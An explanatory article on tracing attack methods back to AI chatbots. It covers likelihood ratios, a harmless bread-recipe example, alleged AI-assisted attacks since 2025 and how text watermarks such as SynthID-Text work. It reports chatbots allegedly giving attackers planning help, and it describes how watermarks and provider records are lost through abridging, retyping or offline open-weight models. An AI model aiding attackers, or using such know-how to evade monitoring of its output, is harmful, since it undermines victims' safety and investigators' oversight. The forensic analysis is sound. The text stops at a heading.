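# Tracing Attack Methods Back to AI Outputs: Watermarks, Writing Style and Copied Errors

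## What would it take to trace an attack method to an AI model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, often answer questions about how to do something with a protocol, which is a written step-by-step method with materials, amounts and timings. If an attacker followed a protocol, investigators will want to know where it came from, and an AI model is now one possible source. To trace the method to a model, they must find marks of the model's output in what the attacker left behind, then judge how easily those marks could have got there some other way.

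If a chat history survives on a phone or in a provider's records, investigators can do much of the tracing simply by reading it. Tracing is harder when the attacker has wiped the account or ran the model on a laptop that nobody has found. Investigators may then have only a few pages of handwriting or a text file with no named author. If there is no writing at all, specialists have to work out what the attacker did from equipment and residues.

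Two existing fields address similar problems. Forensic linguists infer who wrote a text from its language. In biology, researchers try to infer which laboratory built an engineered piece of DNA. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes this work. In a 2021 contest, the best system picked the right laboratory out of more than 1,300 in 81.9 percent of cases. The idea behind that result, that a designer's many small choices together form a pattern, also applies to written methods. But the pattern points to the builder and doesn't show where the builder learned the method. The article also warns that adversaries may plant false signatures and that reliable attribution will probably need several lines of evidence. Both warnings apply at least as much to text, because anyone can type it.

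### Four claims that are easy to run together

"AI was involved" can mean any of these, in rising order of difficulty:

1. An AI model produced this text.
2. This particular model produced it.
3. The attacker used it.
4. It changed what the attacker did.

People often take evidence for one of them as evidence for the next. A detector flags a file as machine-written and a headline names ChatGPT, although the detector never compared ChatGPT with its competitors. Or a good comparison does lead to one model, and a prosecutor concludes that the attacker consulted it, although somebody else may have made the file and the attacker may never have opened it. Or the attacker plainly followed the file, and a commentator concludes that the model made the attack possible, although the attacker also owned a book with the same instructions. (That last mistake is about uplift, the difference AI help makes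 to what a person can do, compared with the other means available.)

Forensic scientists face the same problem with glass, blood and DNA. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), separates questions about the source of a trace from questions about what a person did, and both from guilt. The University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* treats whether glass on a defendant's clothing came from a smashed window as a question of source, and whether the defendant fired a gun as a question of activity. The Regulator warns that confusing these questions can lead experts to give misleading evidence and courts to reach the wrong verdict. Whether a model produced a text, and which model, are questions of source, while whether the attacker used the text is a question of activity. Whether the text changed anything fits neither category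 well, because the answer depends on what the attacker would have done without it.

Text analysis is only part of tracing an attack method to an AI model. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes eight forensic tasks and the weaknesses of each. Methods for detecting AI-generated text are prone to bias and perform poorly on short or edited passages. Identifying which model likely produced a text is difficult because a model's signatures change between versions. Heavy editing makes it hard to determine the degree of AI involvement. All eight tasks concern how a text was produced, so even a perfect method for any of them would not show that somebody acted on the text.

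The four claims also don't strictly build on one another. An attacker might read a chatbot's answer and later write notes from memory in their own words. No model produced those notes, but the attacker did use one, and it may have mattered a good deal.

### A bread recipe as the example

A recipe is a harmless kind of protocol. Suppose a chatbot gives this one for a white loaf (every figure is made up for illustration): "Chill 10 g of salt in the freezer for 20 minutes so that it does not shock the yeast. Mix it with 500 g of flour, 330 g of water and 7 g of dried yeast. Knead the dough, let it rise for an hour, fold it eleven times, shape it, make five slanting cuts in the top, and bake at 220°C for 35 minutes."

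Most of that could appear in any cookbook, so it gives little evidence of where a copy came from. The eleven folds and five cuts are arbitrary, since ten folds or four cuts would have worked as well. The chilled salt is a hallucination, which is a step, value or reference that a model invents and presents as fact.

Real AI systems do garble recipes. The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025) describes an AI-assembled version of a Christmas cake by the food blogger Eb Gargano, which gave a baking time of three to four hours at 160°C for a 6-inch cake. According to the article, Google's AI summaries combine parts of her work with other people's. An odd baking time might therefore originate with the model, or it might come from someone's recipe for a much bigger cake. Gargano's blog is a common source, a text from which both the model and a person could have taken the same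 material.

### How a model writes, and who runs it

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends. The operator can adjust a setting called temperature to make unlikely tokens more or less likely to be picked, and can use other settings to exclude them altogether.

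How much the draw matters depends on the place in the text. After "bake at 220 degrees", the next token is almost bound to be some form of "Celsius". After "then fold the dough", many continuations would do. Entropy measures how open the choice is. With p for the probability of each possible token, it is

H = −Σ p ln p

and it is near zero when one token is almost certain. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, turn it into something easier to picture by taking e to the power of the average entropy, which gives the effective number of plausible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give exactly 4. If one token has a probability of 97 percent and three others have 1 percent each, the number is about 1.2.

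In the main experiments, which used Meta's Llama models, alignment tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant) cut the effective number of choices by a factor of two to five overall. In the most extreme cases, the number fell from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. In most cases it also fell as the answer went on. A tuned assistant therefore tends to answer the same question in much the same way each time.

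Predictable output is harder to trace by watermark but easier to test by repeated sampling. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens that someone with the key can detect. When the model has almost no choice of tokens, there is little room for the pattern. But if a model recommends eleven folds on nearly every run, investigators can ask it for the recipe a hundred times and count how often that number appears.

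The count helps to single out one model only if other models give a different count, and the evidence on how much models differ is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, found that models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models often produce strikingly similar answers, with long stretches word for word the same. If that held for recipes, the eleven folds might suggest that the method came from a chatbot without showing which one. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, so much of the measured similarity is just what answers to the same question have in common. They find that some effect remains, and they do not settle whether the hivemind is real. The dispute is about open-ended requests, such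 as one for a metaphor about time. Investigators would have to test separately how far models share arbitrary choices in the protocol at hand.

Who runs the model also matters. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, where the provider can store conversations and build a watermark into the sampling. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google was already marking the Gemini chatbot's responses with a scheme called SynthID-Text. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's servers. The user then controls the sampling, and there may be no record outside the user's own machine. Dathathri and colleagues concede that enforcing a watermark on such models is difficult. Users can also train them further, which, as Mikros notes, complicates any claim about which model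 a text came from.

Open-weight models do have an advantage for investigators, who can keep an exact copy for tests, while a provider may change or withdraw a hosted model. The two categories also overlap. Many companies host open-weight models for their customers, and their servers may hold records as other providers' servers do.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose investigators find a handwritten bread recipe that includes the chilled salt. Forensic scientists express the weight of such a finding as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. The ratio then updates whatever odds the rest of the case supports:

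odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose investigators ask the chatbot for a recipe 100 times and 40 of the answers put the salt in the freezer, while 1 in 200 recipes that people wrote without any model does the same. Assuming that a writer who used the chatbot copied its answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.005 = 80. If the other evidence put the odds at 20 to 1 against the chatbot being the source, they are now 80 / 20, or 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 80 percent.

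The finding multiplies the odds that the chatbot is the source by 80. If those odds had started at 8,000 to 1 against, they would still be 100 to 1 against after the finding. Reading the ratio of 80 as odds of 80 to 1 that the chatbot is the source is a mistake known as the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. In its guidance, the Regulator asks experts to guard against this mistake in their reports.

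The strength of the evidence depends on the rival explanation. The rival explanation changes from row to row below, while the handwriting and the chatbot's rate of 40 in 100 stay the same.

| Rival explanation | Share of its recipes with chilled salt (made up) | Likelihood ratio for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A person's recipe with no link to any model | 1 in 200 | 80 |
| Another company's chatbot | 30 in 100 | 1.3 |
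| A baking blog that the chatbot learned from | 100 in 100 | 0.4 |

Between the chatbot and the blog, the chilled salt slightly favors the blog. The 80 percent figure is also unreliable, because it assumed that the only alternative was a recipe with no link to a model. If the blog was as plausible as the chatbot to begin with, the three candidates (chatbot, unconnected recipe, blog) start in the proportions 1 : 20 : 1. Multiplying each by its rate of chilled salt gives 0.4 : 0.1 : 1. Adding the blog as a candidate therefore lowers the chatbot's probability to 27 percent, although the evidence is the same.

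For this reason, forensic scientists try to settle on the competing explanations before they see the results. The Regulator's guidance says to compare them in mutually exclusive pairs, and warns that if the ratio would be near one whatever the test found, the method may be unable to address the issue. Under the guidance, scientists can give a number when they have good data, an order of magnitude when the data are limited, and only a description in words when they rely on experience alone. For a protocol, the 1 in 200 is the hard figure to obtain. Anyone with access to the chatbot can count its answers, but finding out how often people write a given step without its help requires a large and relevant collection of protocols written by people.

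### What the recipe could carry, and what survives

Dathathri and colleagues describe three ways to identify a model's text: check it against a stored record of everything the model has written, look for statistical features of machine writing, or test for a watermark. The second overlaps with stylometry, which uses statistics about writing style to infer who or what wrote a text. A protocol's content can also carry two other traces, arbitrary choices and hallucinated steps. How much of each kind of evidence remains depends on what the attacker did with the model's answer.

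| Trace | Pasted into a file | Retyped word for word | Abridged into notes | Only carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Survives, if there was one | Survives, apart from slips | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Writing style | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Arbitrary choices | Survive | Survive | Survive where the writer kept them | Survive where they leave a physical mark |
| Hallucinated steps | Survive | Survive | Survive where the writer kept them | Survive where they leave a physical mark |
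| Match with a stored copy | By wording | By wording | By content | By reconstructed content, if at all |

An exact copy of a watermarked text keeps the watermark, even if the copy is handwritten, because the watermark lies in which tokens follow which. In the SynthID-Text experiments, the secret key and the four preceding tokens together determined which candidates the sampling favoured. One changed token therefore disturbs the test at that token and the next four, so a few retyping errors in a long text have little effect on the result.

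Abridging is much worse. A baker's note might read "500 fl, 330 w, salt 10 (freezer 20), fold x11, 5 cuts, 220/35". This keeps almost none of the model's token sequence, and the shorthand is the baker's own style. But the note still includes the freezer and the eleven folds, which are the most useful parts of the recipe for tracing it.

If the baker wrote nothing down, investigators have only the loaf. They can see its five cuts, and a laboratory could estimate how much salt it contains. But nobody can count the folds in a baked loaf, and the most distinctive step in the recipe, freezing the salt for 20 minutes, leaves no trace because the salt dissolves like any other. That leaves the five cuts, which plenty of bakers make without anyone's advice.

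If the model was hosted and the provider kept the conversation, the full answer still exists, whatever has happened to the attacker's notes. Finding it can be difficult. A pasted paragraph is a much better search term than a list of eight numbers. If investigators have only what was made from the instructions, they would do better to start from a name, a device or an account.

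## How was AI use established in attacks since 2025?

Since January 2025, officials in several countries have alleged that attackers or would-be attackers used AI chatbots. In most of these cases, their evidence was the suspect's chatbot conversations or what the suspect told them. None of the published accounts below mentions a watermark, a comparison of writing style or an error copied from a model's answer. Police laboratories may have tried such tests without announcing it, but investigators who can read the conversations have little need for them. Google has reported an AI-assisted software exploit, but that case involved no physical attack. Many of the cases have not reached trial, so much of what follows is allegation.

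### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

At the start of January 2025, a US Army soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. The blast caused minor injuries to seven people. Within a week, Las Vegas police announced that he had used generative AI, including ChatGPT, to help plan the attack. According to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan the attack* (2025), they based this on a review of his ChatGPT searches, several of which concerned subjects connected with the attack. Police were still examining his laptop, phone and watch at the time. They may have found the searches on one of those devices or obtained them from OpenAI, but the article doesn't specify which.

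Livelsberger also left letters and notes. The parts that officials described were about his grievances and the people he had lost, so they are relevant to his motive but contain no method to trace. The remaining source is his searches, which are good evidence of what he wanted to know. The police's claim that ChatGPT helped him plan also depends on what ChatGPT answered and whether he acted on it.

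In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. His AI use became public in June, when federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with sending him materials. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites "records from an AI chat application" showing that Bartkus researched explosives three days before Park came to stay with him in January. Officials did not name the application, so the public cannot tell which model he used. NBC Los Angeles's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) adds that the FBI said Bartkus looked up related information on his phone.

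The NBC report describes chat records only from Bartkus, though it opens by saying that both men used the chatbot to help plan the attack. The Justice Department attributes the research to Bartkus alone. Park may have read the chatbot's answers or heard about them, but showing that would require separate evidence.

Bartkus consulted the chatbot almost four months before the bombing. In between, according to the affidavit, he and Park spent time "running experiments" in a garage. The final device could therefore have been based partly on the chatbot's answers, Park's knowledge, their own experiments or other reading. Investigators also found handwritten notes at Park's home. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't describe a comparison between these notes and the chatbot's answers, though one might have been worth trying if the chat records had disappeared.

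### The Florida State University shooting

The fullest public record concerns the shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee, where a gunman killed two people on 17 April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. OpenAI told the Florida Phoenix, a news site, that it learned of the shooting later that month, identified an account "believed to be associated with the suspect" and voluntarily gave the information to police. The local State Attorney's Office eventually gave reporters more than 13,000 messages dating from March 2024 onward, according to the Florida Phoenix's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026). NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reported that court filings showed more than 200 AI messages in evidence by April 2026.

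State Attorney Jack Campbell, whose office released the messages, declined to discuss them. He said in WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman* that investigators generally get such material through warrants, subpoenas and other methods a judge has approved, much as they would get a suspect's diary. He added that conversations with AI often give investigators information about what a person was doing and thinking.

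This log is unusually informative because its last question, asked earlier on the day of the shooting, was about the student union where the shooting took place. If Ikner was the one typing, the sequence is strong evidence of what was on his mind, but weaker evidence that the answer changed his plan, since he could have known the building's routine as a student.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, drew a much bolder conclusion from the messages and opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. He said that ChatGPT had offered "significant advice", according to CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role*. His prosecutors had told him that if a person gave the same answers, they would charge that person with murder, but he conceded that he was not certain OpenAI was criminally liable. The company replied that ChatGPT had given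 factual answers found in public sources and had not encouraged a crime. It has since asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports.

Campbell treats the chat logs as evidence about the suspect, while Uthmeier treats the same logs as evidence about the chatbot. In a motion filed in October 2026, Ikner's lawyers asked for everything the state had gathered in its criminal and civil cases against OpenAI, including anything that might help him on guilt or penalty. The trial, originally due to start in October 2026, is now due to begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. No jury will assess what the messages prove before then.

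### Cases that rest on an admission

In 2025, a federal grand jury indicted Michael Gann, a 55-year-old from Long Island, over seven homemade bombs he allegedly meant to set off in New York City. Gann told the authorities he had learned to build them with AI tools, according to Anews' *Man accused of using AI to build bombs, planned Manhattan attacks* (2025), which relays an NBC News report on the court documents. An Instagram post led to his arrest. The Anews article doesn't name the tools or mention any chat records that would confirm his account.

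French police arrested a 17-year-old in the Sarthe region in 2025 for allegedly planning terrorist attacks. He and his lawyer both confirmed that ChatGPT had influenced his radicalisation and planning, according to the OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks*. This is an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, so it's a weak source for details.

An admission can reveal AI use even when no records survive, and it is direct evidence that the suspect used the model, which a chat log can only suggest. But suspects have reasons to distort the truth. A teenager facing a terrorism charge may want to shift some of the blame to a chatbot, and another suspect may credit a chatbot to protect the friend who taught him. Few people could accurately repeat a model's answer months later, so a confession is also weak evidence of which parts of a method came from the model.

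### When the provider raises the alarm

In several cases from 2026, the AI company or an international police body contacted local police before anyone had carried out an attack:

- In Győr, Hungary, police detained a 16-year-old in September after an American AI company alerted the FBI to his messages about violence. They seized his phone and computer only afterwards, according to 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026), a Hungarian news report.
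- In Sydney, police arrested a man in October after Interpol flagged his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Prosecutors said that the chats let them understand what was in his mind. His lawyer called them a stress-induced outburst with "no weight behind" it, in The Straits Times' *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*.
- In Lahore, Pakistan, police arrested a 17-year-old in November over an alleged plan to bomb a college, after the FBI and Anthropic passed on information about his conversations with Claude. His laptop held data from the conversations, but the raid turned up no explosives or weapons. According to Rediff's *Pakistan Arrests Teen For Alleged AI-Assisted Bomb Plot On School* (2026), investigators had yet to establish whether the plan had gone beyond talk.

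Here the investigation starts with the AI use, and police have to find out whether there was ever a real plot. After an attack, by contrast, police know that harm was done but not where the method came from.

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, all about attack planning it judged credible and imminent. The figure comes from *Southport Inquiry*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics of evidence given to the British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in July 2024. The inquiry also reviewed a list of more than 30 cases involving eleven AI models. In one, an engineer linked to the November 2025 attack near Delhi's Red Fort had allegedly used both ChatGPT and YouTube. Even with a complete chat log, investigators could not be sure how much of his method came from each.

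The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, has a shorter list in *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), which covers only Europe and North America and counts at least eleven extremist plots since the start of 2025. The paper opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026. Police allege that he used AI in potential planning but have not released the details, so outsiders can't judge how good the evidence is.

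### Alleged chemical and biological plots

The chemical and biological cases are fewer and less well documented. Most involve an alleged plan to poison one person.

A Wisconsin virus researcher, Makoto Kuroda, admitted contaminating a colleague's water bottle and shoes with laboratory chemicals, according to a criminal complaint. The complaint cites a police report that he had used ChatGPT to research the chemicals in the preceding days. These details come from a news story quoted in Instapundit's blog post *COVID scientist accused of using ChatGPT in alleged poisoning plot against rival*, which doesn't explain how police learned of his ChatGPT use. His job gave him access to toxic chemicals and probably some knowledge of them, which makes it harder to tell what ChatGPT added.

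In a North Carolina case, James Gates says that in September 2025, months after a sudden illness, he found a list of substances and doses in his wife's handwriting. The list had reminders at the top to "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT". His lawsuit against OpenAI also includes screenshots of what he says are her conversations with the chatbot. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*.

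This is the only one of these cases in which a document from the scene reportedly pointed to a chatbot. It named the chatbot, so nobody needed to analyse the document's style or errors. The reminders suggest at most that the writer had been using ChatGPT. They don't establish that the list below them came from ChatGPT, and even if it did, that wouldn't prove that anyone had poisoned him.

Police in Brazil arrested a man in June 2026 who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and searched for information about poisons. OpenAI had reportedly alerted the FBI. The man denies any intention to harm his son, and his lawyer says the conversations were not serious. A court released him in August with no formal charges filed, while police waited for laboratory results on substances from his home. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI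 gave investigators his identity and details of his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies seriously limit tracing, because police would have nothing to compare with any written instructions they found in his house. They could show only that he had asked about the subject.

The cases closest to biological weapons come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 described five in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of such weapons. The company found the activity itself and banned the accounts. But it said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, and it reported no attack. The cases are therefore evidence of what people asked a model to do, with no attack method to trace back.

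### The routes compared

The public often learns about AI use from court filings, but investigators rarely discover it that way. The evidence in each filing must have come from a device, an account or a person who talked. After two doctoral students disappeared in Florida in April 2026, for example, prosecutors set out the murder suspect's ChatGPT history in a request to keep him in custody. The Associated Press' *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2 Florida students used ChatGPT* (2026) notes that police can obtain chatbot records as they obtain texts, emails and search histories.

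| Route | Where it appears | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data on a seized device | Lahore; possibly Las Vegas and Palm Springs | The owner wipes, destroys or hides the device |
| Account records from the provider | Florida State University; Brazil, without the replies | The provider has no copy, or the model ran offline |
| An alert from the provider | Győr, Lahore, Brazil | The user's messages don't cause alarm |
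| An admission | Gann; the French teenager | The suspect is dead, silent or lying |
| A document that names the chatbot | North Carolina | The writer doesn't mention it |

Investigators often establish AI use through several routes together. In Lahore, an alert led police to a laptop containing data that they could check against the alert. When two sources agree, they provide stronger evidence than either alone, because the agreement also helps connect the account with a person. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI said only that it believed the account to be associated with the suspect.

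### Attackers who leave no record

All these routes are more likely to reveal AI use by attackers who were careless, talkative or unconcerned about discovery. Livelsberger and Bartkus both died in their attacks and may not have cared what police found later. Someone who plans to escape has more reason to hide the evidence, and if they succeed, the attack won't be listed as AI-assisted.

A made-up baking contest shows how misleading such a list can be. Suppose 100 bakers get their recipes from a chatbot. Sixty leave the conversation on their phones, and the other 40 delete it or use a model offline. The judges catch 54 of the first group and only 2 of the second. Of the 56 users they know about, 96 percent kept their chats, compared with 60 percent of all users. The judges would be wrong to conclude that bakers who use chatbots nearly always leave a record. They also couldn't tell from the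 56 alone that 44 more exist.

Provider alerts are also a biased source, because companies report only the users whose messages they notice and consider dangerous enough. OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 after its user repeatedly asked about gun violence. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent planning, an OpenAI official told the Southport Inquiry. The user opened another account and, in February 2026, allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, a Romanian report by Digi24, cites Wall Street Journal findings that OpenAI also blocked people who had asked about biological agents but did not report them to the police. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to the same report. A user who asks only technical questions and never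 mentions violence is probably much harder to detect among them than one who announces an attack.

Changes in the number of known cases are just as hard to interpret. More attackers may be using chatbots, but providers may also be referring more users to the police, and officers who have read about earlier cases are more likely to look for a chat history.

Researchers can sometimes reach people whom these routes miss. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and learned that it had used AI chatbots to plan attacks. Her evidence didn't require a seized phone or a company's cooperation, but it depended on people having left the group, being willing to talk and remembering accurately, so it has a selection effect too.

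A suspect may have used AI even if a report on the case never mentions it. India's National Investigation Agency accuses three men of planning a mass poisoning with a biological toxin, but its statement, as reported in Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, doesn't mention AI. According to Global News' *Quebec man accused of chemical weapon plot faces terrorism charges*, Canadian police allege that a Quebec man "gathered information" for a chemical weapon but don't say where he gathered it. In both cases, the suspects may not have used AI, or investigators may have either not looked for it or kept their findings for trial.

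Jordan Richardson's case in England is the closest example of a written attack method with no known source. When police arrested him in December 2024, they found handwritten attack plans in his backpack, with detailed instructions for making a chemical agent. A jury convicted him in November 2025. HSToday's *UK Terrorism Case Exposes Dangers of Rapid Online Radicalization* (2025) mentions neither AI use nor any test for it. Richardson had also shared al-Qaeda bomb-making instructions on Instagram, so he had access to extremist manuals. Anyone comparing his notes with a chatbot's answers would first have had to rule out those manuals as the source.

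## How does a text watermark work, and what does a positive result prove?

A watermark test doesn't require investigators to collect every manual an attacker might have copied. Whoever holds the key can estimate the probability of a chance match, so a clear positive can be stronger evidence than any resemblance in style or content. But it is evidence about where the wording came from, and the method described may have come from somewhere else.

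### The favoured-list scheme

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest scheme. Before the model picks a token, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured and an unfavoured part. The same key and preceding token always give the same split. Because the split changes with the preceding token, no word is favoured throughout a text, and a reader sees nothing odd.

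In the strict version, the model may pick only favoured tokens. If half the vocabulary is favoured each time, a writer without the key has about a one in a million chance of producing 20 favoured tokens in a row. But the restriction makes the text worse, because the model has to write something else if "Celsius" falls in the unfavoured half after "bake at 220 degrees".

The softer version only raises the score of each favoured token before the model draws one. In one of the paper's main settings, this multiplies the odds of a favoured token against an unfavoured one by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and one is favoured, its probability rises from 50 to 88 percent. If "Celsius" is unfavoured and starts at 99.9 percent, it falls only to 99.3 percent. The pattern therefore builds up mainly where the model has several likely words to choose from.

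The detector uses the key to repeat each split and counts the favoured tokens. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. It then computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens tested, g is the number of favoured tokens among them, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is favoured at each step. Chance alone would give γT favoured tokens on average. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that average, so z measures how many standard deviations the count lies above it.

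In a made-up example, a bread recipe has 200 tokens, the watermark favours half the vocabulary at each step, and the detector counts 130 favoured tokens. Text without the watermark would average about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. The count is 30 above that average, so its z-score is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Text without the watermark would score that high roughly once in 90,000 times. With a threshold of z = 4, the false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000.

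This calculation assumes that each token's chance of being favoured is independent of the others, which isn't always true of real text. If "dough" happens to be favoured after "the", a recipe that repeats "the dough" 25 times gains 25 favoured tokens from one random split of the vocabulary. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once. Even then, z is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that it produces more false positives than the formula predicts.

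### SynthID-Text, step by step

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, also starts from a key and the preceding tokens, but it replaces the two lists with a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues describe these steps for each new token:

1. The software turns the key and the last four tokens into a random seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
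3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. Three rounds need eight candidates.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random draw settles ties.
5. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

In a two-round tournament with made-up scores, for example, the software might draw "gently", "gently", "over" and "twice" as candidates to follow "then fold the dough". In the first round, "over" and "twice" each score 1 and beat a "gently", which scores 0. In the second, "twice" scores 1 and beats "over", which scores 0, so the model writes "twice". Elsewhere in the recipe, the preceding tokens are different, so the scores change and "gently" may win.

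The experiments mostly used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates per token if every round were actually run. According to Google's *SynthID*, the released software instead adjusts the model's token scores directly.

To test a text, the detector recalculates the scores of the tokens in it. The simplest version averages these scores over all tokens and all rounds. Text written without the key should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should average more.

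The watermark raises scores more when entropy is higher, meaning that the model's probabilities are spread more evenly across possible tokens. If the two candidates in a first-round pair are different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so it scores 1 three times in four. If they are the same token, the score is 1 half the time. With four equally likely tokens, the expected first-round score is 0.69. If one token has a probability of 97 percent and three others have 1 percent each, it is 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Later rounds add less because the earlier ones leave less variety among the remaining candidates. This is why the watermark is weak in short factual text.

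SynthID-Text has two modes. In the non-distortionary mode, each match has exactly two candidates. Averaged over all possible seeds, every token then keeps the probability the model gave it, because the random scores are as likely to help one token as another. The software also skips watermarking a token if the four tokens before it have already appeared in the same sequence in the answer. In the distortionary mode, more than two candidates compete in each match, which strengthens the pattern but lowers quality somewhat. Google chose the non-distortionary mode for Gemini.

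Even in that mode, using one fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out. If investigators ask a chatbot for the same recipe a hundred times and 60 answers recommend eleven folds, the key may account for part of that agreement, and the rate could change if the provider replaces the key.

### How often detectors find the watermark

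The best-known test of SynthID-Text measured whether the watermark affected users' ratings of responses. Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked version of the model and compared users' feedback across nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that the watermark made a negligible difference to quality as users judged it. The result helps to explain why a company would watermark a product used by millions, but an investigator can't use it to estimate how often the watermark can be found afterwards.

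The same team tested detection on smaller open-weight models, using everyday questions that call for an explanation of several sentences. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written answers. SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling, the best earlier non-distortionary method, in texts of the same length, and its advantage was larger when the model had less choice of words. They also tested a detector that could abstain in uncertain cases. Among the texts it did classify, it found 95 percent of the watermarked ones, with 1 percent false positives.

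Nemecek and colleagues later tested the open-source version on two other open-weight models and found much weaker detection. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports the results OpenAI has published for its own scheme, textGrain. The table compares both with the original favoured-list scheme.

| Scheme | Tester | Tokens | False positive rate | Watermarked texts detected |
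|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured list | Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 200 | 0.003% | 98.4% |
| SynthID-Text | Nemecek and colleagues | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text | Nemecek and colleagues | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | 200 | 1% (target) | About 80% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | 400 | 1% (target) | About 95% |

The rows are not a fair ranking of the schemes. The favoured-list result comes from a small early model continuing news-like text, with a watermark that deliberately shifts the model's probabilities. Nemecek and colleagues used the simple average score, whereas Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a detector trained on examples, which performs better. The Nemecek figures may therefore understate what Google can do with its own detector. The textGrain figures are OpenAI's own and cover subjects with flexible wording, such as psychology.

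The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the share of watermarked texts detected divided by the false positive rate. It is 39 for SynthID-Text at 200 tokens and about 33,000 for the favoured list. A verdict of "watermarked" doesn't show whether a text just passed the threshold or far exceeded it, so investigators should ask for the score. According to Nemecek and colleagues, public detection tools generally withhold it.

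The trained detector has no guaranteed false positive rate, which is a drawback in court because a false positive could amount to a wrongful accusation. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, avoids using a trained detector for this reason. SynthID-Text also has versions of its score that give a p-value, the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high. A forensic laboratory may prefer one of these even if it misses more watermarked texts.

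Poor calibration can make false positives much more common. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a version of SynthID from a research toolkit flagged 5.4 percent of human-written texts and returned "uncertain" for 80 percent of the texts tested. One flagged human text was a standard typing-test sentence. These results show that the name SynthID doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. They don't give the error rate of Google's deployed detector, which is different from the version tested here.

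### Who uses text watermarks now

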